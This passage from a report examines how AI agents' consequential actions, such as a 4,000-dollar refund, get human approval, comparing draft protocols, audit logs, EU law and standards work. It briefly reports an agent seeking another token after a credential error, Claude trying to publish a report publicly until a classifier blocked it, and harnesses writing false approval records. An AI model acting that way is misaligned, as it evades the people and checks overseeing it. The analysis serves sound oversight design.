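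Consent comes from the user whose login the agent submits. In the supplier's support chat, that would be the customer, so the draft suits personal shopping agents better than company refunds.

### The designs compared

| Proposal | Who chooses the approver | What carries a signature | What silence means | Whom the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | Nobody: the question goes to the agent's user | The details, and the acceptance, but not by the person | Undefined | The confirmation server |
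| AADP | The company, outside the protocol | Nothing | The approval expires and no payment goes out | The decision point and every enforcement point |
| CHAP | The workspace's rules | Every message, by its sender, if the company adds the signing module | A preset answer for short questions, undefined for reviews | The coordinator and the agent that pays |
| HEM | The company, in an ordered list | The request, by the governing software, and the type of decision, by the person | The next person, then suspension or the end of the session | The governing software |
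| Evidence challenge | The refund service's policy, indirectly | The evidence, but not the challenge | The challenge expires | The refund service and whoever issues the evidence |
| Agent operation authorization | The agent, by submitting a user's login | The consent record and the token, by the server | The agent gets no token | The authorization server |

None of the six offers a standard way to state each approver's limit. HEM comes closest to finding the right person because it requires the company to list names in order. But it could still pass the refund to a deputy without the authority to approve it, unless the supplier kept a separate list for each range of amounts.

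CHAP's signing module reduces how much the supplier has to trust the coordinator. Each participant signs their own messages, so the coordinator can't forge the manager's approval. It could still fail to record a message, but the sender would have a copy. Without the module, the supplier has only the coordinator's account of what happened.

A supplier could combine several of these designs. AADP would hold the refund, HEM's list would identify the manager, and CHEQ would show her the details. The September version of AADP makes this a little easier with an optional field where the decision point can refer to an approval record from another system. Saha mentions one worked combination, with a receipt format that Schrock also designed.

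Each protocol describes the refund differently. CHEQ uses a list of named parameters with explanations, and AADP uses a different structure with its own names. The evidence challenge reduces the refund to a digest, and the agent-operation draft turns it into a rule. Somebody has to write software to translate between them, and a mistake in that software could attach the manager's approval to the wrong refund even if every protocol worked as designed.

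### Status and use in late 2026

| Proposal | Authors' affiliation | Status in early December 2026 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | Five9, Bitwave and Cisco | Expired on 22 April 2026 after one version | None named |
| AADP | Independent | Third version, expires on 5 March 2027 | onedoor, the reference implementation |
| CHAP | Brightbeam AI | The company's own public draft, version 0.2 | Two implementations from the same project |
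| HEM | MyAuberge K.K. | Fifth version, expires on 10 December 2026 | None named |
| Evidence challenge | EMILIA Protocol, Inc. | First version, expires on 4 January 2027 | A reference implementation with tests |
| Agent operation authorization | Alibaba and Cisco | Third version, with an expiry date of 17 September 2026 | Open Agent Auth, in public beta |

All of these except CHAP are Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals. The "Standards Track" label on AADP, HEM and the agent-operation draft shows the status their authors hope for and doesn't imply IETF endorsement. An expired draft can be revived, but Rosenberg and colleagues have published no second version of CHEQ under its current name.

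Saha's 20 August version of AADP listed several requirements that onedoor did not yet meet, including support for the second request that cites an approval. By September, onedoor's library could handle that request, and its tests covered two programs trying to use one approval at the same time, but its ready-made web interface still couldn't accept the reference to the approval. Onedoor also rejected amounts written as "40.00" when checking them against a limit, although the draft requires that form and uses it in an example.

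One experimental connector for onedoor reports each action when it receives the permit, before it has acted, so the supplier's records could show a completed refund that never happened. Saha documents all of these faults, so they are easy to check for. A decision and a report together take about half a millisecond on one machine, which adds almost nothing to the minutes or hours the manager takes to answer.

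Saha knows of only one outside use of AADP, a set of test records that another developer created based on the draft's rules for evidence. The records show that someone else could work from the text, but they don't involve any approvals in a business.

CHAP's TypeScript and Python implementations both support all 39 operations and pass the same tests. This is good evidence that the specification is complete enough to implement, but weaker evidence that independent developers would interpret it the same way, because one project produced both versions. Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to build a third. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) reports that Brightbeam released the protocol in June for regulated businesses.

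Work on the agent-operation draft seems to have moved to a broader one. The revision history in IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2025) lists nothing after March 2026. In July, the three people who wrote that draft and colleagues from Okta and Alibaba published *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which combines several OAuth extensions and includes evidence of consent. *Open Agent Auth* implements the February version of the older draft, so its users may soon have to choose between the two.

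None of the proposals includes results from a company that uses it to approve real payments. Sato mentions a guest-service agent that reaches people through WhatsApp and LINE, but gives no figures. Shahid and colleagues consider CHAP ready for early production pilots and list comparative studies as future work. A pilot at a business like the furniture supplier could measure how many requests reach the right person, how long answers take and how many wrong refunds the approvers catch.

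## Who answers for an approved action, and what record proves it?

None of the proposed protocols specifies who is to blame when an approved refund turns out to be wrong. Suppose the finance manager approves the 4,000-dollar refund, and the supplier learns after paying it that its warehouse had already shipped replacement desks. The supplier's director will want to know whether the finance manager was entitled to approve the refund. The supplier and the customer may argue over who bears the loss. An outside auditor will want proof that the finance manager approved it.

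Who is responsible for an action is a separate question from what record proves that someone approved it. A company may have to pay for something that nobody there approved, and an approval by the right person may leave no proof.

### How businesses divide up a payment

Businesses dealt with this long before agents. Many keep a written table of signing authority, much like the table of approvers the supplier needs for its agent. The owners or the board hold that authority and delegate parts of it, so the manager's 5,000-dollar limit comes from someone with the authority to grant it.

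Separation of duties then splits each payment among several people. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual control, in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the company records the approval independently. Before the supplier had an agent, a support employee might have requested the refund, the finance manager might have approved it, and a bookkeeper might have paid it. At the end of the month, someone compared the books with the bank statement. For large transfers, a company can also have its bank require one person to enter the payment and another to release it under a separate login.

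A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. Mistakes also become less likely if the two people check independently. If each misses half of the wrong payments and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If both rely on the same misleading screen, as Citibank's staff did with the Revlon payment, the second person adds little.

This division of work also means that different parties hold the records. Anyone who wanted to fake an approval afterwards would have to make it match the support employee's request, the bookkeeper's entry and the bank's statement.

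### One program writes everything down

An agent can undo much of this without anyone having decided to. It proposes the refund and calls the payment tool, and the program that runs it records the proposal, the manager's answer and the payment. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. For the paper, an AI model searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. It found none, and a model from another vendor reached the same conclusion. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself.

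The agent also doesn't count as a second person. Suppose the manager tells it to refund a friend's order and then approves its request. She has both proposed and approved the payment, but software that compares only account names will treat the request and the approval as coming from different people. The approval system should record who instructed the agent and treat that person as the proposer.

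### Why the agent's own log can't settle the matter

Suppose the supplier tells its auditor that "a person approves every large refund". Zhao argues that nobody can check this claim until the supplier specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version might be "Every refund above 500 dollars that the agent issued in March had prior approval from a person whose limit covered it, under version 3 of the refund policy." The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

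Now suppose that the only record is the agent's log, with the line "refund 4,000 dollars, order 8841, approved by finance manager, 10:05". At least two histories fit it:

- The manager approved the refund at 10:05, and the harness recorded that.
- The manager never saw the request, and the harness wrote the same line anyway.

The log is identical in both histories, so the auditor's rule, applied to the log, returns the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where she never saw the request, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where she approved it. A rule that is never wrong must therefore return "undecidable".

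A simple coding mistake can put a false line in the record without anyone being dishonest, as in the n8n workflow that wrote "Approved" after a rejection.

The same reasoning applies to refunds missing from the log. If the agent could have issued a refund without recording it, the log would look the same whether or not it had, so the log can't support a claim about every refund. Signing each entry doesn't help, because leaving out a refund doesn't invalidate the signatures on the others.

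The proof sets a high standard because it considers only rules that never give a wrong verdict. Zhao does not consider how auditors work in practice, which is to check samples and accept some risk of error. A log from well-tested software is still evidence, and for most refunds it will be correct. It is weakest as evidence when 4,000 dollars has gone missing and the people who control the log stand to lose from an accurate record.

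Zhao works through an invented case about emails. Here is the same reasoning applied to refunds, with separate logs from an approval system and a payments company:

| Agent's log | Approval system's log | Payments company's log | Verdict on the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, approval no. 17 | No. 17: finance manager, $4,000, order 8841 | $4,000 paid | Followed the policy |
| $4,000, "ok" in chat | No approval, and the log is complete | $4,000 paid | Broke the policy |
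| $4,000, no approval number | The log for that hour is lost | $4,000 paid | Undecidable |
| Nothing | No approval | $4,000 paid from a shared account | Undecidable until someone establishes who paid it |

The refund approved in chat contradicts the claim about March, however many others followed the policy. The policy required an approval in the approval system. The manager may well have typed "ok" and meant it, but the only evidence is in a log that the agent's software wrote. Zhao cites an IETF working-group draft on agent authorization, under which confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its details, so a log could meet the minimum and show a refund without the amount.

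### Seals, careful readers and a second writer

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain could replace an independent record. Each entry in a hash chain contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later edits break the chain. They added one to a harness, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because it only detects changes made after an entry is written.

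Careful reading didn't work well either. The researchers made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

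An outside record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and software compared it with the harness's record to find omitted or fabricated entries. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

It also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the reply or the rejection, which left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. But across all 365 unaltered records, the checks found only 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

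These were programming tasks with no business approvals. A ledger of traffic with the model would show that the agent asked to issue a refund, but not that the finance manager agreed. An independent record of her agreement has to come from the system in which she answers.

For refunds through Stripe, the supplier can already have an independent record, because the agent's software writes neither the approval record nor the payment record. For other actions, a signed confirmation from the company's login provider could serve the same purpose. Independence depends on who can change the record, so buying the approval database from another vendor doesn't help if the developer who maintains the agent can edit it.

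Somebody also has to compare the records. At 150 large refunds a year, the supplier would match about 13 a month with approvals, which would take perhaps half an hour. Zhao recommends this kind of routine matching but hasn't tested the method. The proofs assume that independent writers record events accurately, so a faulty approval system could still produce a wrong verdict.

### What a tamper-evident log adds

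An independent record also needs protection from later editing. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to keep such a record.

PunkGo uses a Merkle tree. It computes a fingerprint of each log entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of 10,000 entries contains a particular approval, PunkGo needs only 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, because 14 rounds of pairing can cover 16,384 entries.

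When an action needs approval, PunkGo logs the request and holds the action. If a person approves, it checks the agent's permissions again before continuing. If nobody answers within the time limit, it treats that as a refusal.

In testing, Zhang altered one of five stored entries, and recomputing the fingerprints revealed the change. A separate verifier confirmed all ten of the proofs it received. In another test, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted actions and blocked five forbidden ones. By design, it kept no entry for the blocked attempts, so an auditor would not learn that the agent had tried to exceed its permissions.

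Someone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, rewrite the log and rebuild the tree. Zhang proposes running PunkGo on protected hardware and depositing the tree's root with an outside party, but had implemented neither. The supplier could get much of the benefit by emailing the root to its accountant every evening, because a log rewritten later would no longer match the accountant's copy.

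The more serious limit is that PunkGo records what the agent reports. If the agent refunds 4,000 dollars and reports 400, PunkGo will protect the false entry just as it would a true one. An agent that reports running a command must include the result, so an approval hold on that report would apparently come after the command had run. The supplier would still need the payments company's record and an approval gate before the payment.

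### Following one action to the end

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose seven questions for tracing a single action from permission to remedy. For the desks, they would be:

1. **Permission:** Who allowed the agent to handle refunds, for which accounts, and until when?
2. **Action:** Which step moved the money?
3. **Trace:** What evidence connects the complaint, the policy and the payment, and who can see it?
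4. **Checkpoint:** What holds the refund before it goes out, and who can refuse it?
5. **Validation:** What evidence does the checker have besides the agent's account, and can the checker stop the refund?
6. **Recovery:** Who can get the money back, and how quickly?
7. **Contestation:** How can someone affected by the decision have it reviewed?

Contesting an action or recovering from it takes more than proof that someone approved it. A customer wrongly refused a refund by an agent can't see the supplier's logs and may not know that an agent was involved. A reference number and the name of a department that can reopen the case would help that customer more than a tamper-evident log.

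Shi and DiFranzo looked for such mechanisms in 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its activity records. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, four an independent checker, two a means of recovery and one a way to challenge a decision. One person did most of the classifying, and the sample favoured technically detailed documents. The counts cover only what is documented, so the products may have other safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo haven't tested whether using the seven questions improves anything.

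They also warn against recording everything, because detailed logs can expose customers' data and turn into surveillance of staff. An approval record, for example, seldom needs to include the customer's whole conversation.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

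The EU AI Act has no general requirement that a person approve each action. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many older articles, including Zhang's, give the original date. Most systems in use before the new dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

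*Annex III* covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and decisions on public benefits. It doesn't list ordinary refunds or business contracts, so it wouldn't cover the furniture agent. It would cover an agent that screened the supplier's job applicants, even with a human approver. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a condition of compliance that doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

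The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. But those may be self-written logs, which can't prove an approval, and the article doesn't require an independent log.

### When an agent commits the company

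Contract law applies to many more agents. If the supplier's agent accepts an order for 600 desks at half price and nobody approved the discount, the supplier might hope that the missing approval releases it from the deal.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024 by the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), offers little support for that. Under its attribution rule, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't escape this rule merely because the result was unexpected, though a separate article deals with unexpected actions. A model law isn't binding until a country enacts it, but some national law already takes a similar approach. A statute reproduced by ICT Policy Africa provides that a contract made by automated systems isn't invalid merely because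 no person reviewed it.

Under the exception for an agreed procedure, the supplier and a regular customer could agree that no order above 10,000 dollars binds either of them until a named person has signed it. An internal approval rule would then also protect the supplier against the customer. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated dealings between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May.

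The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case of a company being held liable for what its software told a customer. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this. According to Law360, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that defence and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports damages of $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

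The decision carries limited weight. It came from an online tribunal that hears certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and other courts don't have to follow it. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent can issue the refund itself. Still, Moffatt didn't have to show that any employee had approved the chatbot's answer. If the furniture agent wrongly promises a refund, the supplier may likewise be liable even if the finance manager never saw the promise. Her approval matters mainly inside the company, where it helps establish who made the mistake.

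### The approver who takes the blame

This puts the finance manager at risk of becoming a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The approver protects the company and the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

Suppose the supplier grows and its agents send the manager 200 requests a day. At four and a half minutes each, proper review would take 15 hours. She approves most of them in seconds, as people with that workload tend to do, and one is a costly mistake. A signed, independent, tamper-evident record then proves that she approved it. Better records make it easier to blame her unless they also show the conditions she worked under.

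The objection is strong, and naming an approver doesn't answer it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies in Europe are already documenting oversight badly, with teams pointing to an organisation chart and assuming that this is enough. Shi and DiFranzo write that a person isn't a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the action has taken effect.

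The usual reply is that approvers must be given authority, time and information. Article 26 covers much of this for high-risk systems, though it doesn't mention time unless "support" includes it. The finance manager needs the authority to refuse a refund without having to justify the delay to the head of support. She also needs the photographs and the shipping record. To give her enough time, the supplier has to limit how many requests she gets or hire another approver.

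The approval record should therefore store what the manager saw and how many other requests were waiting. If the request left out the replacement desks, the record would suggest that the fault lay with whoever designed the request. The record would protect her only if the supplier couldn't edit it afterwards, and she should be able to get a copy.

If the supplier can't give her these conditions, it would do better to remove her from the process. The director could sign a standing rule that lets the agent issue refunds up to a set amount, with a daily limit. More wrong refunds might go out, but the director would answer for the losses, having chosen to accept that risk.

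## Why is there no standard yet, and is one needed?

The furniture supplier can decide for itself who signs for what. A standard would have to work for approvals that pass between products and companies that decide this differently, and nobody has finished one. The Access Request and Approval Profile (AARP) is the attempt that has got furthest in a standards body. A working group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes OpenID Connect, made it an official draft in June.

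In AARP's main example, which is similar to the refund, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set amount. The company's policy software replies that the payment needs approval first, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. After a manager approves, the software checks the policy again and allows the payment. The manager approves "through the organization's existing process", so the company still has to find the right manager and show her the payment.

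### How CHEQ expired

No working group had adopted CHEQ, the draft by Rosenberg and colleagues in which the refund service itself supplies the question. The IETF's page lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The draft expired in April 2026, and the page gives no reason for the expiry. Drafts lapse unless someone renews them, so this wasn't a rejection.

Rosenberg and Jennings kept working on agents. Rosenberg also has a draft with White called AAuth, which would extend OAuth. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that Dick Hardt independently wrote a quite different proposal with the same name. Rosenberg and Jennings took part in a July meeting about founding an IETF group for agent protocols. They may have wanted a group in place before they finished CHEQ, but that is a guess. They may also have seen too little demand.

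A draft can stay active without a group. Saha and Sato have kept AADP and HEM active by submitting new versions on their own. Vandoulas (2026) has done the same with *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)*, another one-person draft, which includes "Human Approval Gates". But when the sole author of a draft stops, nobody else has to continue it, so a payments company has little reason to build on it.

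### What the standards bodies are working on

In a non-binding show of hands at the July meeting in Vienna, people voted 154 to 51 to form a group based on the draft charter, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). They also voted 124 to 38 that its initial scope was wrong. Although 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the protocols.

The draft charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) would have allowed work on something like CHEQ. It excluded user interfaces but allowed "protocol-level user confirmation" as a way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. However, the confirmation would come from the user, and the organisers expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is authorized to do, so the finance manager's approval would fall partly within each group's work. Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization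 information was very complicated and that nobody had shown it could be passed around safely. He suggested waiting until others had built something that worked.

DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth group. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there doesn't mean accepting it.

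One of these drafts fits the refund well. In Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues' *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (2026), the refund service answers the agent's call with a signed description of the refund, which the agent must pass on unchanged. An authorization server then uses the company's own policy, which the draft doesn't define, to decide who must approve. It obtains the approval and issues a token for that refund. The approver can be a manager or another owner of the resource, and need not be the customer. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 27 December 2026.

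In November, the IETF also held a session on auditing agents. The session was about whether to start a group, so the agenda excluded presentations of solutions. Rosenberg was listed as a speaker.

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. The bigger problem for the refund is that it needs a pause, a policy decision, a verified person and a record, and different groups are working on each.

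### Which explanations hold up

The best documented explanation is that standards work began with identity. Alex Olivier, who co-chairs the group behind AARP and co-founded the authorization company Cerbos, writes that the identity community spent years standardising how people and programs prove who they are. Standards for what they may then do came later. New projects still often start with identity. For example, CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, is developing an open identity standard for agents that work across companies.

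The lack of a standard may have as much to do with how new the proposals are as with anything else. CHEQ appeared in October 2025, and AARP became a working-group draft eight months later. Both are very recent for proposals that several industries would have to adopt.

Every company defines authority differently and often leaves it unwritten, which may partly explain why there is no standard. Consistent with this, both AARP and Rosomakho and colleagues' proposal leave the choice of approver to local policy. But the variety can't be the whole explanation, because banks deal with the same variety by letting each customer state who may release its payments. A protocol could likewise carry the answer "approved under our policy" without describing the policy.

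Vendors may also gain from keeping approvals inside their products, because a company that has trained its managers on one vendor's task list will find it harder to leave. The OpenID Foundation says that "proprietary integrations" currently fill the gap, but that doesn't establish a motive. Staff at Zscaler and Ping Identity helped write the transaction challenge, and Okta and SailPoint publicly support AARP. These companies sell identity and security software, so they gain if approvals pass through it. A vendor of office automation software might prefer that approvals bypass it. None of this shows that any vendor has blocked a standard.

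Other companies' ownership of the channels approvers use is an even weaker explanation for the lack of a standard. Slack or Microsoft would have to cooperate for a manager's click in their apps to count as a verified approval, but a standard could work without their help because a chat message can link to an approval page.

A new protocol also faces a circular adoption problem. Under the transaction challenge, a service may send its signed question only if it knows, from the agent's announcement or some other way, that the agent can handle one. A payments company therefore gains little from adding the feature before agents support it, and agent developers gain little from supporting it before payments companies do. The gap between 137 willing writers and 42 willing implementers suggests that this obstacle is real, though the two questions weren't specifically about approvals.

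### The case for a common protocol

Two invented cases help distinguish the arguments for and against a standard. The first is the 4,000-dollar refund. In the second, the advertising agency's AI agent has drafted a 20,000-dollar extension to a client's contract, and the client has to accept it before the agency books any advertisements.

The OpenID Foundation and the companies contributing to AARP want a common pattern. Their best argument is that it would reduce the number of connectors. If a company has m agent products and n approval systems, connecting every pair takes up to m × n custom connectors. With a shared protocol, each product and each system needs only one, for a total of m + n. Six agent products and five approval systems would need up to 30 custom connectors, or 11 standard ones.

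A protocol also gives an agent something to do when policy stops it. Nick Davis of Okta says agents today work around such limits "in increasingly complex ways". The PocketOS agent did something like this when it hit a credential error and looked for another token. A reply of "not yet, ask the manager" might have been safer than an error, although an agent that still has a powerful token can ignore that reply.

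In the refund case, a standard would help the supplier only modestly. If the supplier has two agents and one approval page, it needs two custom connectors or, by the formula, three standard ones. It benefits only if its vendors supply the standard connectors, so that it doesn't have to build any.

The contract is a much better case for a standard. An agency with 40 clients can't build a connector to each client's approval system, and those clients also deal with other agencies. With a shared protocol, the agency could send the proposed extension to the client's software, which would find the person entitled to sign and return an answer the agency could verify. But existing work is weakest here. AARP's example involves only one organisation. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, says existing authorization mechanisms were designed for a single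 trust domain, meaning one organisation or group of systems that accepts the same authorities.

Standard requests would also be easier to send, so people might receive more of them. An IETF article on agent standards raises the question of whether standardised confirmations would cause prompt fatigue. If a protocol made asking almost effortless for the agent's developer, the finance manager could receive 200 requests a day.

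### The case for existing software

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents "rather than defining new protocols". Its authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies already sell software built on those standards, so they have a stake in whether a new one is needed.

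The argument for using existing standards is still a good one. Security engineers have spent years finding faults in OAuth, and a new protocol would start with faults nobody has found. Login providers, payment services and corporate staff already use the older standards. A company that adds a $4,000 limit to its refund service and confirms the manager's decision through its login provider can have a working approval gate long before a new standard is finished.

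The disagreement with the advocates of a common protocol is smaller than it sounds. Kasselman, Rosomakho and Campbell wrote both this document and, with Karl McGuinness, the transaction challenge. The challenge adds a new message and a new error code, so they apparently think OAuth needs an extension for approvals. Liu and colleagues also build on OAuth, combining existing extensions in their framework. For these authors, the choice is mostly between extending OAuth and starting again.

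The refund easily passes this test, especially if the supplier pays through Stripe. The developers still have to write the table of approvers and the checks, but they would have to write the table under a new protocol too.

Existing software also handles the contract fairly well. The agency's agent can send the extension through an electronic signature service and wait for notice that the client has signed. The client doesn't need an account with the agency, and both sides keep a copy of the text. A signature service is less convenient for decisions that don't look like contracts, such as choosing between two advertisements by noon. The agency would still have to take the client's word that the signer had authority, as with a paper contract.

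### The case for fewer approvals

Anthropic argues for replacing most permission prompts with automatic review, and its comparison of testers with a classifier supports that for shell commands. In an example from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision, so a person had to answer only because something unusual had happened.

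Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and customers can prohibit others.

In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* (2026), Markus Nispel, a technology executive at Extreme Networks, argues that people should review outcomes and boundaries, and give agents more freedom only as they prove reliable. He describes two agents that each repair a network at night without telling anyone. One works within set limits and leaves a summary of what it changed and why. The other makes three more changes, and nothing in its limits requires it to flag them. The second agent shows how much this approach depends on someone setting the right boundaries beforehand.

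Both companies have something to sell. Anthropic says that automatic review makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and that business customers who use it produce about 25% more proposed code changes. It doesn't say it assigned customers to the feature at random, so some of that difference may come from which customers chose to use it. Extreme Networks sells network equipment and management software, and companies will get more out of automated network management if they don't have to approve each repair.

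For refunds, this approach could remove most of the questions. The supplier could raise the agent's limit, ban unusual destinations and hold every large refund for a day so that staff can cancel it. The finance manager would then have to decide only the cases that look wrong. She would also need to see samples of the rest, because the rules won't catch a mistake nobody thought of.

The argument clearly doesn't extend to the contract, because the agency can automate its own decision to make the offer but can't use its own rule to supply the client's consent. The client's acceptance creates the agreement, rather than serving as a check on the agent's work. The client could let its own agent accept extensions below some amount, but the agency would need a way to verify that the client had authorized its agent to do so, which brings back the need for a shared format.

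### The case for stronger proof

A common protocol would carry a forged approval as easily as a real one. If the agent can read the manager's email or operate her browser, it may be able to complete the approval itself. *I-HITL* (Juels, 2026) argues that when the agent may have compromised the approver's system, only a trusted device or something equivalent can ensure that the approval came from a person. *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (Sarginson, 2026) also calls for human authorization that others can verify.

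The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, is the industry body with the most direct interest. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance formed two groups in April, one for agents and authentication and one for payments. Google donated AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. Both companies earn money when people buy things online, so they have good reason to want agents' purchases to be trustworthy and to want a method they helped design to be the trusted one.

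A 4,000-dollar refund probably justifies asking the manager to approve it with a fingerprint on their phone, which takes seconds, but it wouldn't justify giving every support employee a special device. For the contract, stronger proof would help the agency if the client later denied agreeing. But a fingerprint can't establish that the device belongs to the client's authorised signer, so the agency has to establish that first.

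### Where they part

How many actions need a person is partly an empirical question. Nispel cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to take people out of the loop within a year, but such plans often slip. If standing rules and a one-day hold cut the supplier's 150 large refunds to 20 questions a year, the finance manager could answer those in Stripe, and a new protocol would save almost nothing. With the same rules and hold, a bank or an insurer might still have thousands of questions spread over dozens of products.

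Approvals that cross company borders make a stronger case for a standard than approvals inside one company. A company can order all its teams to use the same login provider and approval page, but nobody can give that order to both an agency and its clients. Advocates of a standard argue mainly from examples. Measuring what share of consequential approvals need an answer from someone outside the company would help settle how urgent a standard is. If the share is tiny, email and electronic signatures will be enough for a long time.

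The remaining disagreement is whether a standard can carry authority or only messages. It can carry a company's statement that someone has authority. OAuth already has a similar arrangement, called identity chaining, for access between organisations. According to DeCock, the IETF's leadership approved it this summer. One organisation's authorization server sends a statement supporting a request, and the other organisation's server either accepts it and issues its own token or rejects it. A client company could use the same method to state that a named employee may accept a particular contract.

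Such a statement should reveal as little as possible. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it. The agency has more reason to know the signer's name, because it may need to enforce the contract, but it doesn't need to know her approval limit. If it learned that she could approve up to 50,000 dollars, it might well price its next proposal just below that.

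The agency would also have to decide which companies' statements to trust, and both sides would need the same description of the contract, including the version of the text. A standard can help with both problems, but it can't check the client's internal list of signers. If the client forgot to remove an employee who changed jobs, its server would still confirm her authority, and the agency would receive a valid approval from someone who no longer had the right to give it.
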